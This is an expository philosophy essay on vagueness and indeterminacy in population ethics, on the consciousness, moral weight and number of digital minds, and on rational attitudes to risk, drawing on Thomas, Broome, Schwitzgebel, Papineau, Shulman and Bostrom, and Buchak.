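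Thomas argues that the two claims conflict when outcomes are uncertain. Let A be a world of many excellent lives, Z a larger world of lives barely worth living, and Z+ a world like Z but with ten times as many people. Getting Z+ for certain seems better than a gamble between Z and A if the chance of A is small enough, say one in a trillion trillions.

Suppose Z+ for certain is still better when the chance of A is 1 in 100. Then the gap in value between A and Z cannot be enormously greater than the gap between Z+ and Z. In ordinary expected-value terms, it is less than 100 times as great, and Thomas needs only the safer claim that it is less than a million times as great. Now let Z++ have a trillion times as many people as Z+. If the value of extra lives does not diminish, the gap between Z++ and Z is far more than a million times the gap between Z+ and Z. So Z++ is better than A, which Parfit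 denied.

Imprecision does not block this argument, because one gap can be more than a million times as great as another even if neither has an exact size. Parfit's defenders could instead deny that getting Z+ for certain is ever better than taking the gamble. They would then have to give up a guaranteed improvement for any chance of A, however small, much as Lexical Totalists must refuse any risk to autonomy.

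The toy model has the same problem if it ranks gambles by the expected number of satisfactory lives. Thomas says that such models do not seem very promising and that some pessimism is still warranted. Vagueness makes it easier to believe that there is a threshold no one can find, but not that crossing it could matter so much.

### A vague critical level

One way of introducing vagueness into population ethics handles risk better. On critical-level views, adding a life makes a population better only if that life's welfare is above some critical level, c. Each life contributes its welfare minus c, and the value of a population is the sum of these contributions. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is zero.

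Suppose world A has 10 billion lives at welfare 100, and world B has 1,000 billion at welfare 2. In billions, A is worth 10 × (100 − c) and B is worth 1,000 × (2 − c):

| Critical level | Value of A | Value of B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | B |
| 1 | 990 | 1,000 | B |
| 2 | 980 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 950 | −3,000 | A |

The two worlds are equally good when c is about 1.01, and B is better only when c is lower. If every critical level from 0 to 5 is permissible, it is indeterminate which world is better. Adding more people to B would not remove the indeterminacy, because at any level above 2 each extra life makes B worse. Raising its people's welfare to 6 would remove it, because B would then be better at every permissible level.

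This model also explains where the exchange rates in the earlier toy model might come from. One excellent life is worth (100 − c) ÷ (2 − c) modest ones, which is 50 when c is 0 and about 500 when c is 1.8. Once c reaches 2, no number of modest lives is enough, so the critical-level model can also represent the views of people who reject every finite exchange rate.

The critical-level model also differs from Thomas's model in which comparisons it makes indeterminate. Suppose that the people in B had welfare of 50. With a critical level somewhere between 0 and 5, B would be determinately better than A. On Thomas's model it would be indeterminate which was better, because 50 lies inside the range where the threshold might fall. If they had welfare of 2 instead, A would be determinately better on Thomas's model, but the comparison would be indeterminate on the critical-level model. So two people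 can agree that population ethics is vague but disagree about which comparisons are indeterminate.

*What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) gives a formal argument for preferring a range of critical levels. It allows a ranking of risky prospects to be incomplete but keeps the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, that axiom requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change which is better. Together with some basic axioms and a principle that links what is better overall to what is better for individuals, it leads to a view with a set of critical levels. On this view, one prospect is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as great at every level in the set. Incompleteness is therefore compatible with a sensible treatment of risk. Lexical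 views can also satisfy independence, but they violate the standard axiom of continuity, which implies that a certain gain is better than a small enough chance of a greater one.

A range still has some unwelcome results. When c is 5, world B is worth −3,000 billion, while 100 billion people suffering at −20 are worth −2,500 billion and so rank higher. Preferring suffering lives to good ones in this way is called the Sadistic Conclusion. When c is 0, the model implies the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Neither conclusion is true at every level from 0 to 5, so neither is determinately true. But every level implies at least one of them, so it is determinately true that one or the other holds.

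Gustafsson (2019), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, defends a version that replaces vagueness with incomparability. Populations are incomparable when the permissible critical levels disagree, so both conclusions are false. Incomparability alone still leaves some populations of bad lives no worse than some populations of good ones. Gustafsson therefore adds a category of "undistinguished" lives, which are not good, bad or neutral. If the lives in world B belong to this category, then the view can decline to rank B above a suffering population without failing to rank good lives above bad ones. This removes the contradiction with common sense only if people can accept that a life at welfare 2, which its owner may be glad to have, is not a good life.

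### Greedy neutrality

Many people are drawn to a range because they think that creating a person is usually neither good nor bad in itself. As Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and points out that much ordinary reasoning depends on it. For example, when governments value road safety, they count the lives saved but not the survivors' future descendants, who will eventually far outnumber the survivors.

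If there is a range of neutral welfare levels, adding a person within it must be incommensurate with adding nobody, not equally good. The small-improvement test shows why. Suppose welfare levels of 1 and 4 are both in the range. Adding a person at 4 is better than adding the same person at 1, so the two additions cannot both be equally as good as adding nobody.

Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is greedy, because when a policy adds a person, its good or bad effects on others may no longer make it determinately good or bad. Suppose a policy adds a person with welfare of 4 and lowers an existing person's welfare by 2. The net change is 4 − c − 2, or 2 − c. With critical levels from 0 to 5, this ranges from +2 to −3, so the policy is not determinately bad even though the only existing person it affects is worse off. If the policy instead raised the existing person's welfare by half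 a unit, the net change would range from +4.5 to −0.5, so the policy would not be determinately good.

Broome applies this to global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are born, because those who die early will have no more children and mass migration affects birth rates. The number of people added or removed this way will almost certainly exceed the number killed. If their existence is neutral in the greedy sense, these effects on population may make it indeterminate whether global warming is bad overall, even though the intuition of neutrality was meant to let people ignore them.

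Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, likewise defends views on which adding a person is on a par with adding nobody. Their position has some plausibility, because if a new life is incommensurate with no new life, it would be surprising if every combination of that life with a small harm had a clear overall value. The harm is still bad for the person who suffers it, and people may have duties not to inflict it whatever the combination's overall value.

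But these replies do not restore the practical convenience of neutrality. Broome concludes that we have to give up the intuition, at least as a claim about what is good. He favours a vague critical level, but the arithmetic is the same as in the example above, so its defenders have to accept that indeterminacy about new lives spreads to many decisions that seemed unrelated to population.

### Whether the theorems threaten morality itself

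Some philosophers draw much larger conclusions from the impossibility theorems. Jeff McMahan has written that problems in population ethics seem to be the greatest challenge to moral realism. Arrhenius raises the worry that if our most carefully considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, no moral theory can be justified. Moberger argues in *Impossible Ethics* (2024) that the theorems support neither anti-realism nor scepticism.

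Moberger asks when an inconsistency should make people distrust a whole way of thinking. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 could not both be true, nobody would know what to trust in arithmetic. But in a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though these beliefs cannot all be true. People's judgments about individual tickets are still very reliable, and they already knew that any one of them might be mistaken.

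Arrhenius's conditions are more like the beliefs about lottery tickets. Each is a claim about every possible population, so it could have a few strange exceptions and still be nearly true. Newton's mechanics turned out to be false in that way, and people still trusted their judgement that apples fall. Some of the conditions were also doubtful from the start. In 2021, 29 authors jointly declared that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. People may find the conclusion repugnant partly because they are bad at imagining very large numbers.

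The case for anti-realism is no stronger. Christopher Cowie suggests that Arrhenius's conditions are built into the concept of goodness, in which case nothing could be good, just as nothing could be a round square. Moberger answers that total and average utilitarians each reject one of the conditions, yet do not seem to have misunderstood the word "good". Another suggestion is that moral judgements are attitudes instead of beliefs, which would make their inconsistency less worrying. Moberger points out that people may have reason to hope for this reassurance, but that it gives them no reason to believe the theory.

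Moberger adds that similar puzzles exist throughout philosophy. Free will, for example, seems incompatible with both determinism and indeterminism, yet moral responsibility seems to exist and to require free will. Few people conclude from this that all philosophical judgement is worthless.

This is a good defence of moral judgement in general, but it is less reassuring about the two futures. Moberger thinks people can still trust their intuitions about particular populations, such as Sweden today compared with Sweden during the Black Death. Almost every theory agrees about that case. The two futures differ hugely in size and quality, and the nearly true principles conflict in such cases and are most likely to have exceptions there.

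The defence also works against attempts to derive indeterminacy directly from the theorems. Learning that one lottery ticket must win does not suggest that the winner is indeterminate. The better evidence for indeterminacy is that nothing anyone has pointed to seems to fix an exact critical level or threshold, though someone who believes in hidden answers will say that this shows only ignorance.

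### Whether the problem is already solved

Knutsson (2024) thinks that population ethics is not especially difficult and that largely correct answers appeared decades ago, in work by Hermann Vetter, Clark Wolf, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige. Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Fehige argues that a satisfied preference is merely neutral while a frustrated one is bad. He compares a life to a barrel of water, which can never be more than full.

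Knutsson himself holds that positive welfare does not exist, so nothing can make up for suffering and the best possible population is an empty one. On this view, neither of the two futures is better than no future at all, and they should be compared by how much suffering each would contain, which the welfare figures of 100 for world A and 2 for world B do not measure.

This view avoids Arrhenius's theorem by rejecting the priority condition. That condition allows someone who is already suffering to suffer slightly more so that enough other people can have excellent lives instead of barely good ones. Knutsson considers such trade-offs immoral and sees no reason why a satisfactory theory should permit them. Most of Arrhenius's theorems rely on a similar trade-off.

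Many philosophers would reject any theory that implies an empty world is the best one. Knutsson replies that the unpopularity of an implication is almost no argument against it, and suspects that people who publish on population ethics tend to be those who already find it unsolved. That may be true, but people who find an answer obvious may also be a self-selected group. Thornley's argument is harder to dismiss. If suffering has absolute priority, we must refuse to increase one person's risk of it by even 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however much happiness others would gain. Knutsson can accept this implication by denying that the happiness counts as a gain, but that will persuade few people who don't already share the view.

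A ranking based on misery also needs to compare different kinds of misery. Temkin and Stuart Rachels describe a series of pains that runs from torture to a very long mild headache. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer, and so seems worse. Thomas's diagnosis applies here as well, since it may be vague how mild a pain must be before no amount of it could be worse than torture. If it is, someone who agreed with Knutsson about everything else could still find no determinate answer to whether there is more misery in a million people in agony or a trillion people with lasting headaches.

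## Whether the moral weight of digital minds has a determinate answer

Comparing populations is hard even when everyone knows who is in each one and how well they live. If the trillion modest lives in the vast future belonged to digital minds, which run on computers instead of brains, people would also need to know whether these minds are conscious, how much their welfare counts and how many of them there are. People might find answers to some of these questions, but others may have no answer.

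A lot could depend on these questions, because digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to expect this. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program, so a digital population could grow in years as much as a human one does in centuries. Digital minds could also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

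Digital lives could also be better than biological ones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal can increase its number of offspring by nearly as much. Designers could remove that imbalance in digital minds. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, they could also build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied.

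Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status than humans. A super-patient's headache would matter more than an equally painful human one. Some philosophers deny that any being could have a higher moral status than humans, but a super-beneficiary would have enormous claims even if its status were only equal to ours.

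Since these advantages draw on several theories of welfare, the argument does not fail if one theory is wrong. But it assumes that suitably designed computers could be conscious. If digital minds have no welfare, making them faster and cheaper does not add any.

### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Pinching your hand produces a conscious experience, while the fine adjustments that keep you balanced as you walk usually do not. Many people find it obvious that a being either has experiences or has none.

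Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that consciousness can have borderline cases. Unless everything is conscious or nothing is, there must be either a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings or a range of cases in between. Most scientific theories make a sharp line implausible. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to memory, speech, planning and other processes. Availability comes in degrees, and the theory gives no reason to pick an exact amount at which consciousness begins.

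A defender of the sharp line could argue that experience may appear suddenly as brains grow steadily more complex, just as water cools steadily and then suddenly freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that even freezing takes time, and that we notice it because many properties of the water change together. Nobody has found a comparable jump between species or in the development of a fetus. If consciousness jumped while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to have very little to do with any of them.

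The jump from no consciousness to some may be tiny, like going from no money to a single penny. But then some creature must have only that tiny amount of consciousness, and it is hard to say which. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. If we keep looking for a simple enough mind, we go past snails and ants towards thermostats, and end up close to the view that everything is conscious.

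The main objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can imagine it. We can imagine a snail having faint, confused experiences, or having none, but a faint experience is still an experience, so neither case is borderline. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon use this point to argue that consciousness cannot be vague, because nobody who understands the concept can describe a clear borderline case.

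Schwitzgebel thinks the objection's demand is impossible to meet, because we would have to imagine what it is like to be in a state that is not determinately like anything. Failing to imagine this may also show only that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people poorly understood what gold was and what it was to be alive, but they could still refer to gold and to living things.

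As Schwitzgebel reports, the philosopher Michael Tye's 2021 book accepts arguments on both sides: consciousness must be vague if it depends on the brain's physical organisation, yet it cannot be vague because borderline cases are inconceivable. Tye's solution is that all matter has a basic property, consciousness*, which has no borderline cases. An animal is conscious when such matter is organised in the right way, and it can be vague whether an animal has that organisation. Schwitzgebel objects that this adds a new fundamental property to everything to satisfy the requirement that we be able to imagine borderline cases, which we have no good reason to accept.

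Schwitzgebel's argument succeeds if consciousness depends on physical or functional properties that come in degrees, as most scientists assume. But it shows only that "conscious" is vague in the way "green" is. Epistemicists think "green" has an exact boundary that nobody can find, and Schwitzgebel suggests that they treat "conscious" the same way. So whether a borderline mind has no determinate status, or has one that nobody can discover, depends on the wider dispute about vagueness.

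Borderline cases may be more common among machines than among animals. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that an AI system need not make information available either to all its processes or to none. Engineers could build systems in which some information reaches half the processes, or in which the broadcast of information starts but never becomes fully established. They could also make billions of copies of these borderline systems, even though evolution may have left few borderline species.

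### When the concept does not reach unfamiliar minds

A different problem could arise even for a digital mind as sophisticated as a human one. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, imagines a "silicon doppelganger" with the same detailed organisation as a human being but different chemistry. Is it in pain when someone pricks it with a pin?

Scientists find out what pain is by looking for something that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. In humans, at least two things fit. One is a physical process, P, that involves carbon-based cells. The other is a structure, S, that P creates but that silicon could create too. The silicon doppelganger has S without P, so it is in pain if pain is S but not if pain is P. Asking it won't help, because it is organised as we are and will say that it is in pain either way.

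Papineau, a materialist, thinks science cannot settle whether the concept of pain refers to P or S because there is no fact to discover. People form the concept from human cases, in which P and S always occur together, so nothing about the concept determines which of them it picks out. He compares this to a community that has a word for whale oil and then encounters a petroleum product that looks and works the same. The community's past usage doesn't settle whether the word names a particular substance or anything with the right appearance and use, so it doesn't settle whether the word covers the new product.

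Most people feel that much more is at stake with pain. They want to know whether the doppelganger really hurts, not how to use a word. Papineau attributes this feeling to a habit of thinking of pain as something beyond any physical process or structure. If it is nothing beyond these, someone who knows all about the doppelganger's chemistry and organisation has no further fact to discover. He says the same about whether the doppelganger is conscious at all. Its state is definite, but nothing settles whether that state is similar enough to human experience to count as conscious.

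This argument is weaker than Schwitzgebel's in one respect, because it requires materialism. A dualist, who thinks that experiences are not physical, can say that the doppelganger either has them or lacks them and that we don't know which. The argument also assumes, as Papineau admits, that no general argument favours S over P. Nicholas Shea has suggested that a concept refers to whatever explains the successful predictions people make with it, such as that they are more likely to remember what they consciously saw. Birch (2022) doubts that this helps, since the brain's organisation and the cells that produce it explain such successes equally well.

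According to Birch, this kind of indeterminacy would matter much more than the mild kind, in which vague boundaries leave a few species in doubt. Suppose nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to a pattern of activity in mammalian neurons or to the function it performs. Birds, fish, octopuses and future AI systems might all perform the function without mammalian neurons. If a conscious being's interests deserve priority over those of a similar but non-conscious being, the moral claims of nearly every candidate except mammals would then be indeterminate.

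Birch considers several rules for deciding how to treat beings whose consciousness is indeterminate, and finds all of them troubling. One would let people treat these beings either as conscious or as non-conscious, provided they were consistent, so the treatment of every bird and robot would follow from one arbitrary decision. Another would treat them as conscious but give more weight to beings that are determinately conscious. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves to do philosophy and forms its own concept of consciousness from its own experiences. By the same rule, these birds could give less weight to humans, whose neurons differ from theirs.

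The example is persuasive because the humans and the birds would agree about every physical fact and differ only in which brains they started from. It also revives the doubt about settling moral questions by studying how people use words. If only the history of a concept separates S from P, it is hard to see why a being's claim to help should depend on which one the concept refers to.

One response is to make moral status depend less on consciousness. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that we should take seriously the view that a being matters morally because of its functional properties, and that consciousness may add relatively little. The doppelganger shares our functional properties, so on this view its moral status could be determinate even if its consciousness is not. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral status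 even if nothing can be good or bad for it. On these views, Papineau's argument would leave less of moral status indeterminate, but people who think that suffering matters because of how it feels will not accept them. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so it has borderline cases of its own.

### How much a digital life counts

Even if everyone agrees that a certain digital mind is conscious, they still have to compare its welfare with a person's, and they may not be able to do so from its behaviour. Economists represent an agent's preferences with numbers called utilities, but multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change what it would choose. Suppose a person and a digital mind both want the last unit of electricity, and getting it has a utility of 1 for each of them. If we multiply the digital mind's utilities by ten, it makes the same choices, but giving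 it the electricity now produces ten times as much utility.

Something other than choices therefore has to fix the scale. One approach gives every agent's preferences equal influence, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. Another sets the weights by what each party could obtain in a bargain, which comes close to "might makes right". A third is based on emotion and psychological complexity, but someone then has to decide how much each counts.

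Whether the moral weight of digital minds is indeterminate or merely unknown depends partly on what welfare is. If welfare consists in pleasure, and pleasures have real intensities that we can compare across minds, then the weight is determinate, however hard it would be to measure. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, there may be nothing more to know once we have described what each agent would choose and feel. Several scales for comparing their welfare could then be equally permissible.

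A similar question is how welfare scales with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build larger minds, the best use of resources is a huge number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the ideal size turned out to be human, though they allow that this might seem more natural if the concept of welfare is anchored in human life. Such a concept may extend to insect-sized or planet-sized minds in more than one way.

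These gaps can change which use of resources is better. Suppose one unit of resources can support either one human life, with a moral weight of 1, or 1,000 digital lives, each with a weight of *w*. The digital lives have a total weight of 1,000*w*, so supporting them is better only if *w* is greater than 0.001.

| Permissible weights | Value of the 1,000 digital lives, in human lives | "The digital use is better" |
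|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0005 | 0 to 0.5 | Determinately false |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1,000 | Indeterminate |
| 0.01 to 1 | 10 to 1,000 | Determinately true |

In the last row, the choice is clear even though the permissible weights differ by a factor of 100. People who agreed on that range would have no reason to disagree about what to build, even if they never agreed on the weight of a digital life.

The lowest permissible weight matters most. As digital lives require fewer resources, each one needs less weight for the choice to favor them. If the same resources supported a million of them, a weight of just over one millionth would be enough. So enough progress in computing will eventually settle the choice if every permissible weight is above some positive number, but not if zero is permissible. Zero is permissible if non-conscious minds count for nothing and it is indeterminate whether digital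 minds are conscious. Indeterminacy about consciousness can therefore leave the choice open permanently, while indeterminacy about weight alone may not.

Ignorance about moral weight can have quite different results from indeterminacy. Suppose people think there is a 90 per cent chance that these minds have no weight and a 10 per cent chance that each has a weight of 0.1. The average weight is 0.01, so the 1,000 digital lives are worth ten human lives on average, and anyone who goes by averages will choose them. If it is instead indeterminate whether the weight is 0 or 0.1, it is unclear what an average would represent, and neither use is determinately better.

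The example also assumes that adding good lives makes the world better. If the digital lives were only modestly good, a vague critical level could leave even the choice in the last row open.

### How many minds there are

The number 1,000 may be uncertain too. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines scanning the brains of Alice, Bob and other terminally ill 21-year-olds so that each can live on in a computer simulation. The simulations have no contact with each other or with the outside world. One option is to simulate a different life for each of *N* people. Another is to run *N* identical simulations of Alice, which would probably be cheaper because it requires only one scan. If each life has the same value, both options are equally good and the cheaper one is preferable.

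Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He distinguishes two views that would explain this. Replication futility holds that repeating Alice's life adds nothing, while replication inferiority holds that it may add something, but less than a different life would. Boredom, the usual reason for diminishing value, does not apply, because Alice cannot tire of a life she doesn't remember, and nobody outside meets her often enough to tire of her. Fairness is one possible reason for valuing the repeats less, since Alice would get *N* lives while Bob got none.

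Futility could be true because there are many Alices but the later ones add no value. It could also be true because there is only one Alice, if identical processing produces a single set of experiences however many machines carry it out. Kent points out that it is hard even to say what counts as one machine. If we imagine dividing every wire in a computer lengthwise, we could describe it as one computer or as several running side by side.

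Futility seems much less plausible when the life is bad. If Alice's simulation were a lifetime of agony, a second run would seem to be a second atrocity, and few people would accept that it made no difference. Yet someone who believes there is only one Alice has to accept that the second run is harmless. Someone who wants to treat good and bad lives alike therefore has a reason to count every copy.

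Near copies raise a further problem. If an identical copy adds nothing, a copy that differs only in briefly seeing one dot in a slightly different shade can hardly add a whole life's worth of value. So the value of a new life must depend on how much it differs from existing ones, and this requires a way to measure the difference. Kent offers no such measure, and he warns against applying the idea to living people, since it could easily be used to excuse dehumanising a group whose members seem alike. It is hard to believe that any exact measure is the correct one, and if several measures are permissible, so are several counts.

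There may also be no exact number of minds within a single system. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, treat a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as when someone tastes a cake while remembering childhood. They imagine a system with two clusters of processes. Some information reaches both, some reaches only one, and some reaches a few processes in each. If sharing information is what unites experiences, the system might be neither determinately one subject nor determinately two. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a mathematical measure of how integrated a system is, always gives a whole number of subjects. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that, under this theory, tiny differences in structure make huge differences to the count.

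In the earlier case, every permissible weight for a digital life is between 0.01 and 1. If the 1,000 digital lives are identical, and it is permissible to count them as anything from one life to 1,000, their value ranges from 0.01 to 1,000 human lives, so they are no longer determinately better than one human life. Now suppose that different digital lives require five times as many resources as copies. The same resources would support only 200 of them, but these would be worth between 2 and 200 human lives, which is determinately better than one. They would not be determinately better than the 1,000 copies, which are worth five times as much if each copy counts as a separate life.

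Designers can therefore avoid some of these open questions by choosing which minds to create. They could make lives that are clearly different and systems that are clearly one subject or clearly two. If Papineau is right, though, no change to a computer's design would make it determinately conscious, because it would still lack the chemistry that humans share.

### What precaution would require

Insects, like digital minds, could outweigh humans through their numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider the possibility that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. There are about 10 quintillion insects, so their combined capacity would equal that of 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. If moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects' interests would outweigh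 ours. The argument for AI systems is based on deliberation instead. They may soon deliberate as well as humans, and if they do so consciously, they might deserve at least equal rights.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books about beings whose moral status is uncertain, and argue that each contains principles more radical than its conclusions. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch argues for precautions proportionate to the risk of causing suffering, and wants panels of citizens to judge what is proportionate. In *The Moral Circle*, Jeff Sebo takes seriously the ideas that insects and AI systems matter, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, and that we can add up their interests. Together, these ideas seem to imply that it would be better for a runaway trolley to hit a human stranger than two ants. But Sebo recommends policies that help both humans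 and other beings, and says that people may still meet their own needs. In *Animals, Robots, Gods*, Webb Keane draws on anthropology to describe how cultures have long related to beings that are almost human.

The reviewers do not say whether we should accept the radical conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them. Their criticism of the panels, which is particularly relevant to indeterminacy, is that a panel of ordinary citizens would never act like one that represented every species in proportion. If insects had a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of human sentience, the proportional panel would have about a hundred members speaking for insects for each one speaking for humans.

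How serious this is depends on whether there is a hidden fact about how much an insect or an AI system matters. If there is, a human panel is likely to get it wrong in a predictable direction. If there isn't, the panel makes no mistake by picking a weight from the permissible range, but its choice will reflect its members' existing values. Giving insects a hundred times as many seats would not make the procedure neutral either, because someone would have to choose their weight in order to allocate the seats.

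Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that may make knowing the weight less important. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans received 0.01 per cent, the outcome would be about 99.99 per cent as good, by total utilitarian standards, as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Digital minds could also create so much wealth that humans might consider the arrangement at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is making the arrangement last in a world where digital minds could outvote humans.

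The compromise works well if people care mostly about having enough. It works less well for someone who thinks that digital minds count for nothing and that the universe should contain as many happy humans as possible. By that person's standards, the compromise wastes 99.99 per cent of the value the future could have had.

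## Whether there is one correct attitude to risk

People who agreed about how to compare populations and how much digital minds count could put a value on every possible future. They still might not know what to do, because they can only choose policies, which make some futures more likely than others. Suppose that one policy is sure to lead to a future worth 0.4, on a scale where 1 is a superb future and 0 is a future with nothing of value. Another policy gives an even chance of 1 or 0. If everyone accepts these numbers, which policy is better?

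The standard method is to compare expected values, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is higher than the safe policy's 0.4. Yet many people would choose the safe policy, and it isn't obvious that they have made a mistake.

### Weighting the chance of doing better

Caution is easy to explain when each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before, as with money. Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) describes a case where that explanation fails. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She can go to a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected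 value, 50, but it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that decision theory has left something out. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017), she argues that a choice depends on how much a person values the outcomes, how likely the person thinks they are, and the person's attitude to risk. A function, r, represents that attitude. To score a gamble, start with its worst outcome, which the person is sure to do at least as well as. For each step up to a better outcome, add the size of the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth a, b and c, from worst to best, the score is

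a + r(chance of at least b) × (b − a) + r(chance of c) × (c − b).

The function r gives 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it never decreases as the probability rises. If r(p) is p, the score is the expected value. If r(p) is p², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability.

Buchak's example is a choice between a safe job worth 4 and a job at a start-up, which has a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. The start-up's expected value is 4.01, just above the value of the safe job. Someone whose r(p) is p² would value the start-up at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and would choose the safe job. A bolder person whose r(p) is the square root of p would value the start-up at about 4.88 and choose it instead.

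The choice between the two policies is simpler, because the gamble's score is r(0.5). With r(p) = p², the score is 0.25, which is also the average result of tossing the coin twice and keeping the worse outcome. If r(p) = pᵏ, the verdict changes when 0.5ᵏ = 0.4, at a k of about 1.32.

| k | Score of the gamble | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | Gamble |
| 1 (expected value) | 0.50 | Gamble |
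| 1.32 | 0.40 | Roughly equal |
| 2 | 0.25 | Sure future |
| 2.58 | 0.17 | Sure future |

Buchak holds that several attitudes to risk are rationally permissible. People have to balance prudence, which means making sure that the worst outcomes aren't too bad, against venturesomeness, which means keeping open the chance of very good ones. She sees no argument that one balance is better than all the others. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) writes that people can argue about what is likely and what is good with some hope of converging, but that there is "little hope of converging on a unique risk-attitude".

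Buchak does set limits. Someone who never leaves home for fear of an accident may be consistent, but is unreasonable. She guesses that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possibilities about five times as much as the better half, but not much more. That corresponds to the last row of the table. On that guess, every reasonable person would gamble if the sure future were worth only 0.1, but reasonable people could go either way if it were worth 0.4.

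If Buchak is right, a person's attitude to risk can settle which policy they should prefer, but nothing settles which attitude they should have. This resembles Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which it is permissible to prefer either of two options.

### The case for a single attitude

Most decision theorists have accepted the independence axiom mentioned earlier, on which whatever two prospects share makes no difference to which is better. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that put it under pressure. The usual version has four lotteries:

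| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and D to C, because the chances are nearly the same and D's prize is much bigger. These preferences together violate independence, because A and B differ only in the last two columns, where A is identical to C and B to D.

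Suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. By expected value, B beats A by 1.09 to 1, and D beats C by 0.2 to 0.11. With r(p) = p², A beats B by 1 to 0.99, while D still beats C. Buchak's theory therefore allows the popular preferences for A and D. She argues that they reflect consistent values and reasoning, since a person may reasonably care more about what happens in worse cases, and which cases are worse depends on the whole lottery. Her theory rests on weaker axioms than the standard theory does, so the dispute is over whether rationality requires the stronger axioms. People who find independence obvious will say that Allais discovered a common mistake. But the axiom and the preferences are both plausible, and appealing to one will not persuade someone who starts from the other.

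Even if independence is correct, it does not settle the choice between the two policies. Expected utility theory tells people to maximise their average *utility*, which measures the strength of their preferences and need not rise in proportion to value. Someone whose utility is the square root of a future's value gives the sure future a utility of about 0.63 and the gamble an average utility of 0.5, so they can choose the sure future and still obey the axiom. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the standard theorems do not show that an impartial person's utility must be proportional to moral value. If value has no upper limit and gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the axioms even rule out a utility proportional to value. The case for maximising expected value therefore needs a further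 premise about how much impartial people should want each extra unit of value.

Another argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² holds lottery A and will soon learn whether the 89 per cent event has happened. If it hasn't, they can swap their sure million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At that point, swapping will score 1.65 and keeping the million will score 1. But in advance, planning to swap amounts to choosing B, which scores less than A. A person who foresees that they would swap would therefore pay a small fee to have the offer withdrawn. They would end up with a million dollars minus the fee, when they could have had the whole million by turning the offer down.

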